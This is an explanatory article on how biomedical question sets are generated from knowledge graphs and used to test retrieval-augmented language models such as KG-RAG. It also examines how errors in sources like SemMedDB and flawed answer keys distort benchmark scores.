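# Testing retrieval-augmented language models on biomedical questions built from knowledge bases

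## What is tested when a language model answers biomedical questions with retrieved facts?

Biomedical question answering means answering questions about diseases, genes, drugs and the relations between them. Many systems now use a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. The model answers by continuing the user's text, called the prompt. In closed-book answering, the prompt contains only the question, so the model has to rely on its parameters, the numbers set during training.

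Closed-book answers have two weaknesses that matter in medicine, according to He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine*, a survey of the field. Models produce fluent statements that are false, which researchers call hallucination. And the parameters stay fixed once training ends, so the model has no access to later findings. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is meant to help with both. The system looks up material relevant to the question, places it in the prompt, and only then has the model answer. He and colleagues write the procedure as a chain of functions. A retriever R takes a question q and a collection of sources K and returns a set of documents D. A re-ranking step S sorts D by relevance and keeps the best part of it. The language model G then produces the answer from the question and whatever is left:

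answer = G(q, S(q, R(q, K)))

A mistake made inside the inner brackets reaches the model as input, and the model may have no way of noticing it.

RAG is now the usual approach. Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of BioASQ 2026* that most entrants in the question-answering task of the 2026 BioASQ challenge, a yearly competition for biomedical language systems, used some form of multi-stage RAG.

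### Facts stored as triples

The collection K can be a set of journal articles or a knowledge base, which is a structured collection of recorded facts. With a knowledge base, the system can retrieve single facts instead of documents. Such a fact is often written as a triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. For example, the triple "Hypertension, associates, VHL" links a disease to a gene. A knowledge graph stores many triples together, with the things as nodes and the relations as named edges between them. A program can start at the node for a disease and follow the edges to every gene, drug or symptom recorded for it.

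The VHL triple is a gene–disease association, which records only that somebody has found some kind of link between the gene and the disease. The evidence for such an association is often a genome-wide association study (GWAS), in which researchers compare the DNA of many people with and without a disease and list the variants, the points at which people's DNA differs, that are more common in those who have it. This statistical link does not show that the gene causes the disease. DisGeNET, a database of genes and variants linked to human disease, gathers associations from GWAS, expert-curated collections, animal models and the scientific literature, so the kind of evidence behind its records varies widely.

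Some triples do not come from experiments. An ontology is a formal classification of terms, in which uveal melanoma, for example, is a kind of eye cancer. MONDO is an ontology of diseases, and a triple taken from it is true because of how its curators have arranged the terms. A semantic predication is a triple that software has extracted from a sentence in the literature. The database SemMedDB holds predications from PubMed, the main index of biomedical articles, and may include some whose source sentences no person has read.

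### How KG-RAG builds its prompt

KG-RAG (knowledge graph-based retrieval-augmented generation) is a system that answers questions about diseases. Soman, Rose and colleagues presented it in a 2023 preprint, which became the journal paper *Biomedical knowledge graph-optimized prompt generation for large language models* (2024). It came with BiomixQA, a set of 311 true/false and 306 multiple-choice questions. The true/false questions come from DisGeNET, MONDO and SemMedDB. The three models tested, Llama-2-13b, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, date from 2023 and are far behind current ones, but every step of the system is documented, so readers can see where an answer comes from.

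The facts come from SPOKE, the Scalable Precision Medicine Open Knowledge Engine, a graph that combines 41 biomedical databases. The version that KG-RAG uses has 42 million nodes and 160 million edges. *The scalable precision medicine open knowledge engine (SPOKE)* (Morris, Soman and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version with 27 million nodes, of which 24.8 million were proteins, 20,086 were human genes and 10,932 were diseases. The disease nodes follow an ontology, with "is a" edges between them. Edges from diseases to genes come from a database named DISEASES, from OMIM (a catalogue of genes and inherited disorders) and from the GWAS Catalog. Edges from the GWAS Catalog also store a P-value, the probability of seeing a signal at least that strong if the variant and the disease were unrelated. Scripts rebuild the graph every week and in most cases copy the source data unchanged,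 including any errors.

SPOKE's builders prefer experimental findings and curated sources to text mining, the automatic extraction of facts from articles, but some of the graph's edges do come from automated extraction. Morris and colleagues derive the edges between similar diseases by counting how often PubMed articles mention both, and KG-RAG applies a filter against text-mined gene–disease links, which implies that the graph contains some. A later paper, *An agentic AI framework connecting language models to electronic health records*, therefore slightly overstates the case when it presents the edges as coming from curated sources rather than from automated extraction.

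KG-RAG first finds the disease in a question by instructing GPT-3.5-Turbo, without worked examples, to list any diseases the question names. GPT-3.5-Turbo does this whichever model answers later, so the Llama-2 result with retrieval also depends partly on GPT-3.5-Turbo. The system then matches the extracted name to a node in SPOKE, where the spelling may differ. It does so with embeddings, lists of numbers that a small language model assigns to pieces of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each disease name in SPOKE has an embedding of 384 numbers, and the system chooses the node whose embedding is closest to that of the extracted name. If GPT-3.5-Turbo finds no disease, the system uses the five disease nodes closest to the whole question.

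Next the system fetches the neighbours of the disease node. It counts a drug as a treatment only if the drug has reached at least phase 3 of clinical trials, accepts proteins only from the reviewed part of the protein database UniProt, and excludes text-mined gene–disease links. A fixed rule then turns each remaining triple into a rough sentence. For example, the hypertension triple becomes "disease hypertension associates Gene VHL". The system attaches the name of the source. It can also attach evidence such as P-values, but Soman and colleagues left that option off, so by default the model cannot tell a very strong association from a marginal one.

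A well-studied disease can have far more neighbours than a prompt should hold, so KG-RAG prunes them. It embeds the question and each sentence, this time with a model trained on biomedical text, and measures their cosine similarity, which is higher the more closely two embeddings point in the same direction. KG-RAG keeps a sentence if its similarity is above the 75th percentile for that disease and at least 0.5, up to a limit of 100 sentences for true/false questions and 150 for most other tasks. The Baranzini Lab's *Karthik's paper on embedding knowledge graphs to enhance large language models* calls the result the "prompt-aware context" and defines it as the smallest context sufficient to answer the prompt.

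The rule may not deliver that. Because the percentile condition is relative, a disease with 40 recorded facts can pass on at most ten, however relevant the other thirty are. Similarity also depends on wording, and the sentences that link one disease to its many genes differ only in the gene's symbol. Whether the needed sentence is kept can therefore depend on how the embedding model represents a string such as CACNA2D1. Multiple-choice questions may help because they name the candidate genes, which raises the similarity scores of sentences about those genes.

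The final prompt consists of the remaining sentences and the question. Soman and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the models' output, to zero.

### One question, two prompts

The first multiple-choice question in the Hugging Face copy of BiomixQA asks which of five genes is associated with both head and neck cancer and uveal melanoma. The options are ABO, CACNA2D1, PSCA, TERT and SULT1B1, and the answer key lists CACNA2D1 as correct.

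In the closed-book arm, which Soman and colleagues label "prompt-based", the model gets the question and no facts. EvalScope, a software package for testing models, runs the BioMixQA question set this way. Its documentation page, *BioMixQA*, shows the same question with an instruction to reply with one letter from A to E. With five options, a model that never encountered the association in training will still sometimes guess the right letter.

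In the retrieval arm, the same question goes through the steps above. GPT-3.5-Turbo should extract two diseases, the matching step should find two nodes, and the system should fetch the neighbours of both. The context must then contain one sentence linking head and neck cancer to CACNA2D1 and another linking uveal melanoma to it. If pruning removes either sentence, the model has only part of the evidence it needs. Finding both facts is harder than finding one. Soman and colleagues tuned the system on questions naming one or two diseases, and the answers matched the true lists markedly less well when there were two.

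The same model answers the same questions with and without the retrieved context, and both sets of answers are scored against the same answer key. The difference between the two scores therefore measures the effect of adding the context.

### Four things behind one score

A score on such a test is the share of questions where the model's answer matches the answer key. Four separate factors affect the score, and readers can't tell from the score alone how much each one contributed.

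A language model can use what it learned in training with or without retrieval, so it may answer correctly even when the retrieved context is useless. In an example from the documentation of BaranziniLab's *KG_RAG* (2023), however, GPT-4 answers correctly only with KG-RAG. The question is about setmelanotide, a drug that the US Food and Drug Administration approved for weight management in patients with Bardet-Biedl syndrome, a rare genetic disorder. The example supports retrieval, but it is a single question that the developers chose, and a test set has to mix such questions with others that the model could have answered unaided.

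Retrieval can also fail to find the fact. The graph may lack the edge, the extraction step may miss the disease, or a filter or the percentile rule may discard the relevant sentence. In *MedHopper*, a paper on a system for questions that need several linked facts, Taktashov, Biziukova and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators must separate retrieval failures from generation failures, since a model cannot infer a fact that the system has not retrieved. Soman and colleagues tested retrieval separately. They wrote 100 questions from disease–gene associations already in SPOKE, so the graph was certain to contain every answer, and compared KG-RAG with other retrieval methods. One of these, Cypher-RAG, has a language model write a formal database query. It retrieved nothing when the researchers changed the names in the questions to lower case.

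The questions also test whether the model uses the retrieved facts. It may overlook one sentence among a hundred, or trust its training over the context. Soman and colleagues suspect that models differ in how closely they follow supplied context, and suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo follows it more closely than GPT-4 does. The model may also find the right fact but give it in the wrong form. Taktashov and colleagues report answers that named a chromosome when the answer key listed a particular band on it, or the reverse, and exact-match scoring counts these as errors. Multiple-choice questions avoid that problem but let the model guess.

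A little arithmetic shows how easily these causes hide behind one another. Let r be the share of questions for which retrieval delivers the needed fact, u the share of those that the model then answers correctly, and k the share that it answers correctly when the fact is missing. Then

accuracy with retrieval = r·u + (1 − r)·k

With invented values, a system with r = 0.9, u = 0.7 and k = 0.3 scores 0.66, and so does a system with r = 0.6, u = 0.9 and the same k. The first needs a model that reads its context better, and the second needs a better search. The score on the closed-book arm is not a reliable estimate of k, because the questions on which retrieval fails may concern obscure diseases that the model knows little about, and irrelevant sentences in the prompt may mislead it.

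These tests assume that the answer key is right. If the source database records a relation that does not hold, a model that correctly rejects it loses the point. Retrieval can make this worse. SPOKE and DisGeNET both include data from the GWAS Catalog, so the same doubtful record could supply both the answer key and the retrieved context, and a model that repeats it would score a point for an error. How much such shared sources affect the scores has to be judged from the KG-RAG results.

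### Why anyone generates questions from databases

The alternative is to have experts write the questions, as BioASQ does. *BioASQ-QA* (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. An expert writes a question from their own work, picks search terms, searches PubMed, selects enough articles to answer the question, marks every relevant passage in them, and searches again if there is too little evidence. The expert then writes a short exact answer, where the question allows one, and a one-paragraph answer for colleagues in the field. Twenty-one experts had contributed by 2023, producing about 500 questions a year. Nentidis and colleagues count 280 new test questions for 2026, on top of 5,729 from earlier years.

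Those 6,009 questions range from psychiatry to molecular evolution, which leaves few for any one kind of relation. The 10,932 diseases and 20,086 genes in the earlier version of SPOKE alone allow about 220 million gene–disease pairs. Yan (2025), in *Generating a biomedical knowledge graph question answering dataset*, also finds existing question sets for biomedical knowledge graphs small and limited in scope. A program can turn database records into hundreds of questions, but BioASQ's experts avoid controversial questions and discard any that the literature cannot answer before adding questions to the set. Soman and colleagues started from the records and then had domain experts remove the false positives.

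## How does a database record become a question with an answer key?

Most builders of such question sets follow roughly the same procedure, although some change the order or skip a step:

1. Choose a relation. The builder picks one kind of link that the database records, such as "gene, associated with, disease". This choice fixes what the questions can be about.
2. Filter the records. The builder may keep only curated records, discard genes with ambiguous names, or leave out records that would give a question several right answers.
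3. Fill a sentence template. A template is a sentence with gaps, such as "Gene __ is associated with disease __". A program copies the names from the record into the gaps. For an open question it leaves one name out, and that name becomes the answer.
4. Create the wrong answers. Databases mostly store what researchers have found and seldom what they have ruled out, so the program has to produce falsehoods itself. It can alter a true statement, for example by swapping one gene for another, or draw distractors, the options in a multiple-choice question that the answer key treats as wrong.
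5. Remove duplicates. The same fact may sit in a database several times, under different names or from different sources.
6. Review. People who know the field read the questions and delete those they judge wrong or unclear.

The answer key comes straight from the record, whereas a BioASQ expert reads articles and then writes an answer. The key can therefore be wrong because the record is wrong, because the template distorts the record's meaning, or because a statement from step 4 happens to be true.

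### The 617 questions published with KG-RAG

For the true/false questions, Soman and colleagues took gene-disease links from DisGeNET, the classification of diseases from MONDO, and statements about drugs and diseases from SemMedDB. The 306 multiple-choice questions come from two resources, the Monarch Initiative and ROBOKOP (Reasoning Over Biomedical Objects linked in Knowledge-Oriented Pathways). Monarch links genes to diseases and to phenotypes, the observable traits of an organism, across species. ROBOKOP is a knowledge graph that merges several databases. Both are built from records that others compiled, so a question may be several steps removed from the original experiment.

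The paper's main text does not give the templates, the number of questions per source or the method for making the false statements. It leaves these to a supplement, which has a section on creating the test data and a table of sources, according to the preprint by Soman and colleagues. *BiomixQA Dataset* (2024), the description that Karthik Soman posted with the question files, does not give these details either. It lists six sources instead of five, adding SPOKE, which the paper names only as the source of the 100 retrieval questions. The description may list SPOKE because KG-RAG looks up its facts there.

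The missing method matters because some ways of making false statements are much more reliable than others. The builder can reverse a true statement from a classification. If uveal melanoma is a kind of eye cancer, then "eye cancer is a kind of uveal melanoma" is false. The builder can also negate a record. If hypertension and the gene VHL are associated, the statement that they are not associated is false. Both methods are as reliable as the record itself. It is riskier to replace VHL with a gene that has no hypertension record in the database, because a fact missing from a knowledge base may still be true (the open-world assumption).

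The number of questions per source matters too. A statement from MONDO may test little more than vocabulary, since a disease's name often reveals its class, while a statement from DisGeNET may concern a gene that few people have heard of. Without the counts, readers can't tell which kind of question a single accuracy figure for all 311 mostly reflects.

### One multiple-choice question, built by hand

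Like the question about CACNA2D1, each published multiple-choice question has two diseases, five options and one gene, or in some cases a variant, that the diseases share. The question about duodenal ulcer and pancreatic carcinoma is convenient to rebuild.

The builder starts by listing the genes linked to each disease. The answer keys of other questions in the set supply part of both lists:

G(duodenal ulcer) = {ABO, PSCA, …}

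G(pancreatic carcinoma) = {ABO, CLPTM1L, …}

ABO, the gene that determines blood group, is in both lists, so it becomes the key. The program then draws four other genes, which in the published question are YLPM1, CFH, KALRN and STAT6, shuffles the five names and prints the question. The full lists in the source databases are presumably longer and may share more than one gene. If they do, the builder has to choose one as the key and leave the others out of the options, or the question will have more than one right answer.

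The question's difficulty depends largely on its distractors. In the partial lists above, PSCA appears only under duodenal ulcer and CLPTM1L only under pancreatic carcinoma. If those two were options, a model would need to know both of ABO's links. If the four published distractors have no link to either disease, the model needs to know only one of them.

Pairing diseases also favours genes linked to many diseases. A gene linked to m diseases is shared by m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so a gene with two diseases can be the answer for only one pair, while a gene with twenty can be the answer for 190. The answer keys link TERT, a gene that helps maintain the ends of chromosomes, to at least eight diseases, enough for 28 pairs. This may explain why the 306 questions have only 52 different correct answers, a repetition that a model could exploit.

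Some disease pairs test only one fact because one disease is a kind of the other. Ulcerative colitis, for example, is a kind of inflammatory bowel disease, and focal epilepsy is a kind of epilepsy. Any gene linked to the narrower disease is in effect linked to the wider one as well. Dataset builders could use MONDO to find and drop such pairs.

Soman and colleagues also kept some disease pairs in both orders. For example, one question is about myelodysplastic syndrome and psoriasis, and another is about psoriasis and myelodysplastic syndrome. The correct answer is HLA-B in both, and only the distractors differ. A few lists contain the same gene twice, and one disease name still has stray characters from a source file attached to it, so the expert reviewers did not remove every error from the script's output.

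This multiple-choice template can test whether a model recognises a gene recorded for two diseases, but not whether it knows how strong the evidence is. Other kinds of question can test this. In one of Soman and colleagues' demonstrations, GPT-4 has to compare how strongly the genes PNPLA3 and HLA-B are associated with benign liver tumours, and it answers accurately only with KG-RAG, which can supply the statistics. The template also leaves out the population studied, so a link found only in people of one ancestry is presented as though it held for everyone. The true/false statements about drugs have a similar limit, because a bare triple linking a drug to a disease contains neither the dose nor the stage of the disease.

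### Questions about how a drug works

A gene can be associated with a disease without being involved in how a drug treats it. To write questions about mechanisms, Joy and Su (2026), in *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks*, used DrugMechDB, a database of expert-annotated paths that lead from a drug through intermediate steps to a disease. It holds 5,666 paths for 4,583 drug-disease pairs. For a cholesterol-lowering statin, such a path might run from the drug to HMG-CoA reductase, the enzyme it blocks, then to cholesterol production, and finally to the disease. Joy and Su wrote the questions to test their own system, BTE-RAG, which retrieves facts from 61 biomedical sources.

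The researchers made three question sets, each hiding a different part of the path between a drug and a disease. For the gene set, they kept only paths with exactly one gene between the drug and the disease, converted the gene's identifier to its official symbol, and discarded outdated or ambiguous identifiers. They then used a template to ask which gene plays "the most significant mechanistic role" in how the drug treats or affects the disease. After they removed duplicates, 798 questions remained.

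The metabolite set has 201 questions, each asking which biochemical entity a drug affects. It excludes paths made up only of classification links and records with more than one path, and it requires exactly one node from ChEBI, a database of chemical compounds. The third set has 842 questions, each built on a path with exactly one biological process. Each question names the disease and the process and asks for a drug.

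DrugMechDB does not rank the genes in a path, so the "most significant" gene can be identified only because the filter removed every path with more than one gene. The question set therefore leans towards drugs with simple recorded mechanisms. Even in the remaining paths, the disease may involve other genes that the curators left out.

More obviously, a drug question can have more than one correct answer. Several statins lower cholesterol by the same process, for example, but the answer key would contain only one of them. Joy and Su score each drug answer by how similar its embedding is to the key's. Without retrieval, only 129 of GPT-4o's 842 answers reached a similarity of 0.90. Joy and Su attribute the low scores on this set to the abstract reasoning it demands, but some of the low-scoring answers may have been other drugs that fit the question. Among GPT-4o mini's errors, they also found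 chloramphenicol palmitate where the key was chloramphenicol, its parent drug. They list allowing only one correct answer per question as a limitation of all three sets.

Joy and Su do not describe any expert review of the finished questions, and rely on the curation of DrugMechDB. Since each question comes from a record, its drug and disease already have standard identifiers, and the tests with BTE-RAG use these instead of making the system recognise the names. Real users do not supply identifiers. When Joy and Su tested automatic recognition separately, it found everything needed in 89% to 99% of questions, depending on the set. None of the three templates covers dose, side effects, or whether one drug works better than another.

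### Accepting every answer in the graph

*BioHopR* (Kim, Abdulle and Wu, 2025) builds questions that can have more than one right answer. It draws them from PrimeKG, a knowledge graph that merges 20 biomedical databases, including DisGeNET and MONDO, and uses four of its node types: drugs, proteins, diseases and phenotypes. A one-hop question follows a single edge, for example by asking for a disease that a given drug treats. A two-hop question follows two edges and leaves the middle node unnamed. For example, it may ask for a disease treated by some drug that has a given side effect, so the model has to identify a suitable drug itself.

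The program first builds the two-hop paths, then keeps only the one-hop relations that have a matching two-hop path, so that researchers can compare the two kinds of question. It counts every node that the path can reach as a correct answer. This produces 2,494 one-hop and 7,633 two-hop questions. Of the two-hop questions, 3,029 run from a drug through a protein to a disease, while only five run from a drug through a phenotype to a disease. Kim and colleagues report a total of 279,738 answers and an average of 36.65 per question, which is that total divided by the number of two-hop questions alone.

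This design avoids the statin problem, since every statin with the right edges counts, but it gives common and rare answers equal credit. For example, PrimeKG lists 202 side effects for the diabetes drug troglitazone, and a model can name any of them. Several models answered "hepatotoxicity" (liver damage), which is the reason troglitazone came off the market. Kim and colleagues regard such answers as relevant even when they fall outside the answer set.

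Two-hop questions can also seem to have more medical meaning than they do. A drug may target a protein associated with a disease without helping to treat that disease. The answer is correct only in that the graph links the drug to the protein and the protein to the disease. The template cannot express more than that, including how often a side effect occurs or at what dose.

Kim and colleagues report that the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, answered 38% of one-hop questions correctly. In their two-hop results, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini all score 14.57%, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also have identical scores for each of the twelve types of path. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models may share a capability, but a copying error in the results seems more likely.

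### When a language model writes the question

Templates produce stiff, repetitive sentences. A language model can vary the wording, but the question may then no longer fit the answer. Two projects limit that risk with graph queries, which are formal requests for all nodes that match a pattern. Both use SPARQL, a standard query language for data stored as triples.

PrimeKGQA is the larger of the two biomedical sets built on PrimeKG. Yan, Westphal and colleagues (*Bridging the Gap*, 2024) converted PrimeKG into a form that can be searched with SPARQL, then drew 90,000 small pieces of the graph. Each piece has two to four nodes, because the questions that BioASQ's experts write mostly mention two to four biomedical terms. They allowed nine shapes and discarded triangles, since one edge of a triangle adds nothing to the path that leads to the answer.

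The program chooses a well-connected node or edge from each piece as the answer, so the answer can be a thing or a relation. It then runs a query with the answer blanked out. If the query returns something different, such as three diseases instead of one, the program replaces the answer with that result. A language model receives the triples and the answer and writes the question. The paper's abstract gives 85,368 questions, matching the sum of the published subsets, but its conclusion and a later article by Yan give 83,999. Two thirds of the questions involve three nodes.

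In this procedure the answer always matches the query, but the English question may be faulty. Yan and colleagues had two biologists and an IT expert rate 90 questions, ten for each shape. The questions scored only 0.46 for consistency, meaning that the question fits its answer. One question they gave as an example of inconsistency already contains its answer, esophagus carcinoma in situ. The raters also agreed little, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.12 and 0.17, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Yan and colleagues attributed this partly to the raters' inexperience and removed no questions. The set's large size is little reason to use it until someone has checked more of its questions. In January 2025, Yan reported that nobody had yet tested a model on the set.

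The queries can produce complex questions, but only about what the graph contains. Yan and colleagues left out part of what PrimeKG records about its relations because storing it would have taken too much space. As in BioHopR, the queries cannot produce questions about evidence strength or dose.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, set up a stricter loop called KGQAGen, after an audit in which they found many wrong answer keys in existing question sets. They applied it to Wikidata, a general knowledge base, so the topics are mostly art, astronomy and the like, but the method does not depend on the subject. It works as follows:

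1. The program picks a starting entity, such as the Nobel Prize, and samples about 15 of its neighbours in the graph.
2. GPT-4.1 judges whether these facts are enough for a clear question that needs at least two steps of reasoning. If they are not, it names the entities to explore next, the program adds 10 to 15 neighbours of each, and GPT-4.1 judges again.
3. Once the facts suffice, GPT-4.1 writes the question, the answers, the smallest set of facts that supports them, and a SPARQL query.
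4. The program runs the query on Wikidata and accepts the question if the results match GPT-4.1's answers exactly.
5. If they differ, a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, rewrites the query up to three times. The program discards the question if the results still do not match.

KGQAGen's revision loop kept 10,787 of 15,451 generated questions, discarding about 30%. When a query doesn't return the expected answers, KGQAGen revises the query, whereas PrimeKGQA changes the answer. After a few revisions, the Wikidata query may return the expected answers without meaning the same thing as the English question. Zhang and colleagues checked 300 sampled questions by hand and found 289 correct, so this risk seems small in practice.

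A language model could phrase a question about evidence strength or population more naturally than any template. But the loop would still need a graph that stores such details, because the program can only confirm answers that a query can find. The loop also doesn't catch mistakes in the graph, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Questions about whether the graph is right

The question sets described so far treat the database as correct. *BioKGBench* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2024) does this in one part of its test, and in the other the model checks the database for errors. Both parts use a subset of the Clinical Knowledge Graph (484,955 nodes and about 19 million edges), which combines data from many biomedical databases.

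The first part consists of 698 questions. Lin's team wrote templates for 16 kinds of question, had colleagues and experts check the wording, and used a program to fill them with data from the graph. Just over half of the questions follow a single edge, such as "What proteins does the protein O94842 act on?" Others chain several edges. The remaining 15% use the same logic as the KG-RAG multiple-choice questions and ask what two items have in common, such as a pathway in which two given proteins both appear. The questions have no distractors, and the model has tools for searching the graph. Its list of answers is graded by F1 score, which falls for both missing and wrong answers. Because the graph defines the correct answers, these questions test whether a model can search it properly, not whether the answers are true in a patient or a cell.

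For the second part, Lin and colleagues wrote 225 items in which the model has to judge the graph itself. It looks up an entry, compares it with outside databases or research papers, and answers "Support" or "Refute". There are four kinds of check:

- whether a node should still exist (45 items)
- whether the information stored in a node is correct (55 items)
- whether an existing link is real (58 items)
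- whether a link is missing (67 items)

The answer key comes from outside the graph. To check the nodes, Lin and colleagues consulted the update records of databases such as UniProt, which delete or correct entries while the graph keeps its old copy. To check the links, experts read the papers that the databases cite for both linked nodes and decided whether the relation holds. This work is slow, which helps explain why there are only 225 such items.

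The labels "Support" and "Refute" can't show that a link holds only in some tissues or rests on one small study. When a claim says that no link exists, "Support" means only that nobody found evidence of one in the databases and papers consulted. The labels also reflect the databases as of May 2024, so a later correction could make a right answer wrong.

The correct answer is "Refute" for 96 of the 225 items, including 29 of the 100 checks on nodes and 67 of the 125 checks on links. Lin and colleagues looked for entries that databases had removed or changed, and they counted missing links as errors alongside false ones, so these figures do not mean that 43% of the graph is wrong.

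## How often are the source records themselves wrong?

A database record can give a question the wrong answer key in three ways. The software that produced the record may have misread the source sentence. The software may have read the sentence correctly, but the claim may be false or the journal may have since withdrawn the article. Or the claim may be true only under conditions that the record leaves out, so neither True nor False is a fair answer.

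Many published accuracy figures for text-mined records measure only how often the source text was misread. For example, *Networks of neuroinjury semantic predications to identify biomarkers*, a study of mild traumatic brain injury, counted a substance as correct if it matched the source sentence, whether or not the sentence was true.

### From a sentence to a triple

The drug statements in BiomixQA come from SemMedDB, and SemMedDB's triples come from SemRep, a program that the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) developed. SemRep does not learn from examples. It applies hand-written rules to one sentence at a time, as Kilicoglu, Rosemblat and colleagues (2020), in *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep*, explain. One of their examples is "Cystitis, urethritis and pyelonephritis in cattle most commonly result from ascending urinary tract infection". It names inflammations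 of the bladder, the urethra and the kidney, and SemRep processes it roughly as follows:

1. It separates the sentence from the surrounding text, splits it into words and matches any abbreviations to their full forms.
2. It looks the words up in a medical dictionary and groups them into simple noun phrases, treating the last noun in each as the most important.
3. A second program, MetaMap, matches each phrase to a concept in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a collection of many medical vocabularies. Pyelonephritis becomes a concept of the type "Disease or Syndrome".
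4. SemRep searches for trigger words. One of its 1,366 rules links the verb "result", followed by "from", to the relation CAUSES and takes the phrase after "from" as the subject.
5. It checks the candidate against 7,398 permitted combinations of types. A disease may cause a disease, so SemRep records "Urinary tract infection CAUSES Pyelonephritis".
6. Because "and" joins the three inflammations, it records the same cause for cystitis and urethritis.

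All three triples match the sentence, but they omit "most commonly", and cattle appear only in a separate triple, "Pyelonephritis PROCESS_OF Cattle". A builder who copies only a CAUSES triple therefore gets a general statement about disease, without the restriction to cattle.

Some trigger rules also produce triples that are stronger than the text supports. The word "for" can trigger TREATS, so the phrase "vertical banded gastroplasty for morbid obesity" produces a triple in which this stomach operation treats morbid obesity, although the phrase gives only the reason for the operation and not its result. SemRep stores a negated triple when a word such as "not" comes just before the trigger. But in an invented sentence like "Treatment of headache with aspirin brought no benefit", the negation comes after the trigger, so SemRep would probably still record that aspirin treats headache.

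Matching names to concepts is hard because the vocabularies in UMLS often use a word in their own way. In one of them, "influenza" is a synonym for the influenza vaccine. Without correction, MetaMap could also match "best" to vitelliform dystrophy, an eye disease, and "favor" to a brand of food supplement. SemRep's developers keep a list of 706 such matches to block, and they also use a general rule that catches cases like the vaccine.

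### How accurate SemRep is

Kilicoglu and colleagues tested SemRep on 500 sentences drawn at random from 308 PubMed abstracts. Annotators had marked 1,371 predications in these sentences. Precision is the share of SemRep's triples that are correct, and recall is the share of the marked predications that SemRep found. Under strict scoring, which requires the concepts and the relation to match exactly, precision was 0.55 and recall 0.34. These figures imply that about 470 of SemRep's roughly 850 triples were correct. Relaxed scoring, which accepts interchangeable concepts and disregards mistakes in the test set, gave a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.42. Kilicoglu and colleagues consider it the more accurate measure. By that measure, if a question set were built from randomly drawn triples without expert review, about three in ten of its "true" statements would have no support in their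 source sentences.

The largest share of errors, 26.9%, came from MetaMap's matching of phrases to concepts. Another 14% came from choosing the wrong subject or object, which happens when a complex sentence mentions several concepts of the same kind. The trigger rules caused 12.5%. These figures include missed relations as well as false ones. Trigger errors were mostly misses, which leave gaps in the database but do not put false statements into a question set. Choosing the wrong subject or object is more dangerous because the resulting triple combines real names from a real sentence and looks plausible.

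In a second test, on 500 abstracts in which annotators had marked the diseases that chemicals cause, precision rose to 0.90 and recall fell to 0.24. Precision was high partly because a triple counted as false only if both of its names matched a chemical and a disease in the annotations, which excluded most of the naming errors.

Earlier tests, which Kilicoglu and colleagues list, covered one kind of relation each. Some measured only precision.

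| Kind of relation | Predications in test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, such as one drug with another | 288 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| "Is a kind of" | 830 | 0.83 | – |
| Gene and disease | 1,124 | 0.76 | – |
| Relations expressed by a noun, such as "treatment" | 300 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Genes and drug response | 850 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Gene and function | 200 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Interactions between substances | 489 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

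No single error rate therefore applies to all of SemMedDB. Questions about interacting substances would draw on a much higher share of wrong records than questions about kinds of disease.

Results for a well-studied disease can look better. In *A semantic relationship mining method among disorders, genes, and drugs*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2020) ran nine queries about Parkinson's disease, the gene PARK2 and the drug levodopa on four databases and had experts judge the answers. The experts accepted 376 of 435 answers from SemMedDB (86%) and all 148 from PharmGKB, KEGG and UniProt. However, the paper's examples of drugs that treat Parkinson's disease include the dopamine transporter, which is a brain protein, not a drug. The query could return a protein because UMLS groups proteins with chemicals and drugs, and a template would turn that answer into a very odd question.

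### What filtering can remove

Many projects clean SemMedDB before they use it. The simplest method is to drop triples that appear too few times. In *SemaTyP*, a method for finding new uses of drugs, Sang, Yang and colleagues (2018) kept only triples that appeared at least twice, which reduced 39.1 million predications to 17.7 million. They give SemRep's precision as 0.73 and its recall as 0.55, the same values as in the test on genes and drug response, so they may have applied a result from one narrow field to all of PubMed.

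Counting the articles that report a finding works well only if the mistakes are independent. If each reading has a 0.31 chance of error, two independent readings would both be wrong about 10% of the time (0.31 × 0.31). But an ambiguous abbreviation can cause the same mistake in every article that uses it. Counting also discards correct findings that only one article reports and keeps false claims that many articles repeat.

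Other filters deal with vague relations. *MELODI Presto*, a search tool for SemMedDB, keeps only relations that imply a direction or a cause between certain types of concept, which leaves 8.3 million of 103.3 million triples. The *SemMedDB Minimal Reference Ingest Guide (RIG)* from NCATS Translator, a US project that combines biomedical databases, describes a filter that drops relations outside a chosen list and links without a supporting publication. It also names one relation "treats or applied or studied to treat", which suits the gastroplasty phrase far better than "treats". But that name would make an awkward True/False question, since a drug that failed in a trial has still been "studied to treat" the disease.

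A trained classifier can check the sentence itself. In *DrugReX*, Huang, Paek and colleagues (2025) had two experts judge SemRep's output and a third settle disagreements. They combined these judgements with labels from an earlier study and trained several language models on the resulting 8,241 examples to recognise false triples. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.808, so the filter also makes mistakes. Huang and colleagues also removed all negated triples to avoid conflicts, so their graph cannot record that a study found a drug does not treat a disease.

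In *Enhancing the coverage of SemRep using a relation classification approach*, Ming, Zhang and Kilicoglu (2024) used a classifier to find relations that SemRep misses. It had a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.81, and its results on a sample of 12,000 abstracts suggested that it could double the size of SemMedDB. Of 506 new triples checked by hand, 67% were correct. The classifier starts from the names that SemRep has already matched, so it inherits SemRep's name-matching errors, which are the largest source of error.

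### A frozen database and its possible successors

The final update of SemMedDB covers PubMed up to May 8, 2024 and holds 130,480,195 predications from 37.2 million articles, according to the National Library of Medicine's *SemMedDB download* page. NLM stopped maintaining the tools at the end of that year. If a journal retracts an article now, the predications from it stay in the file unchanged.

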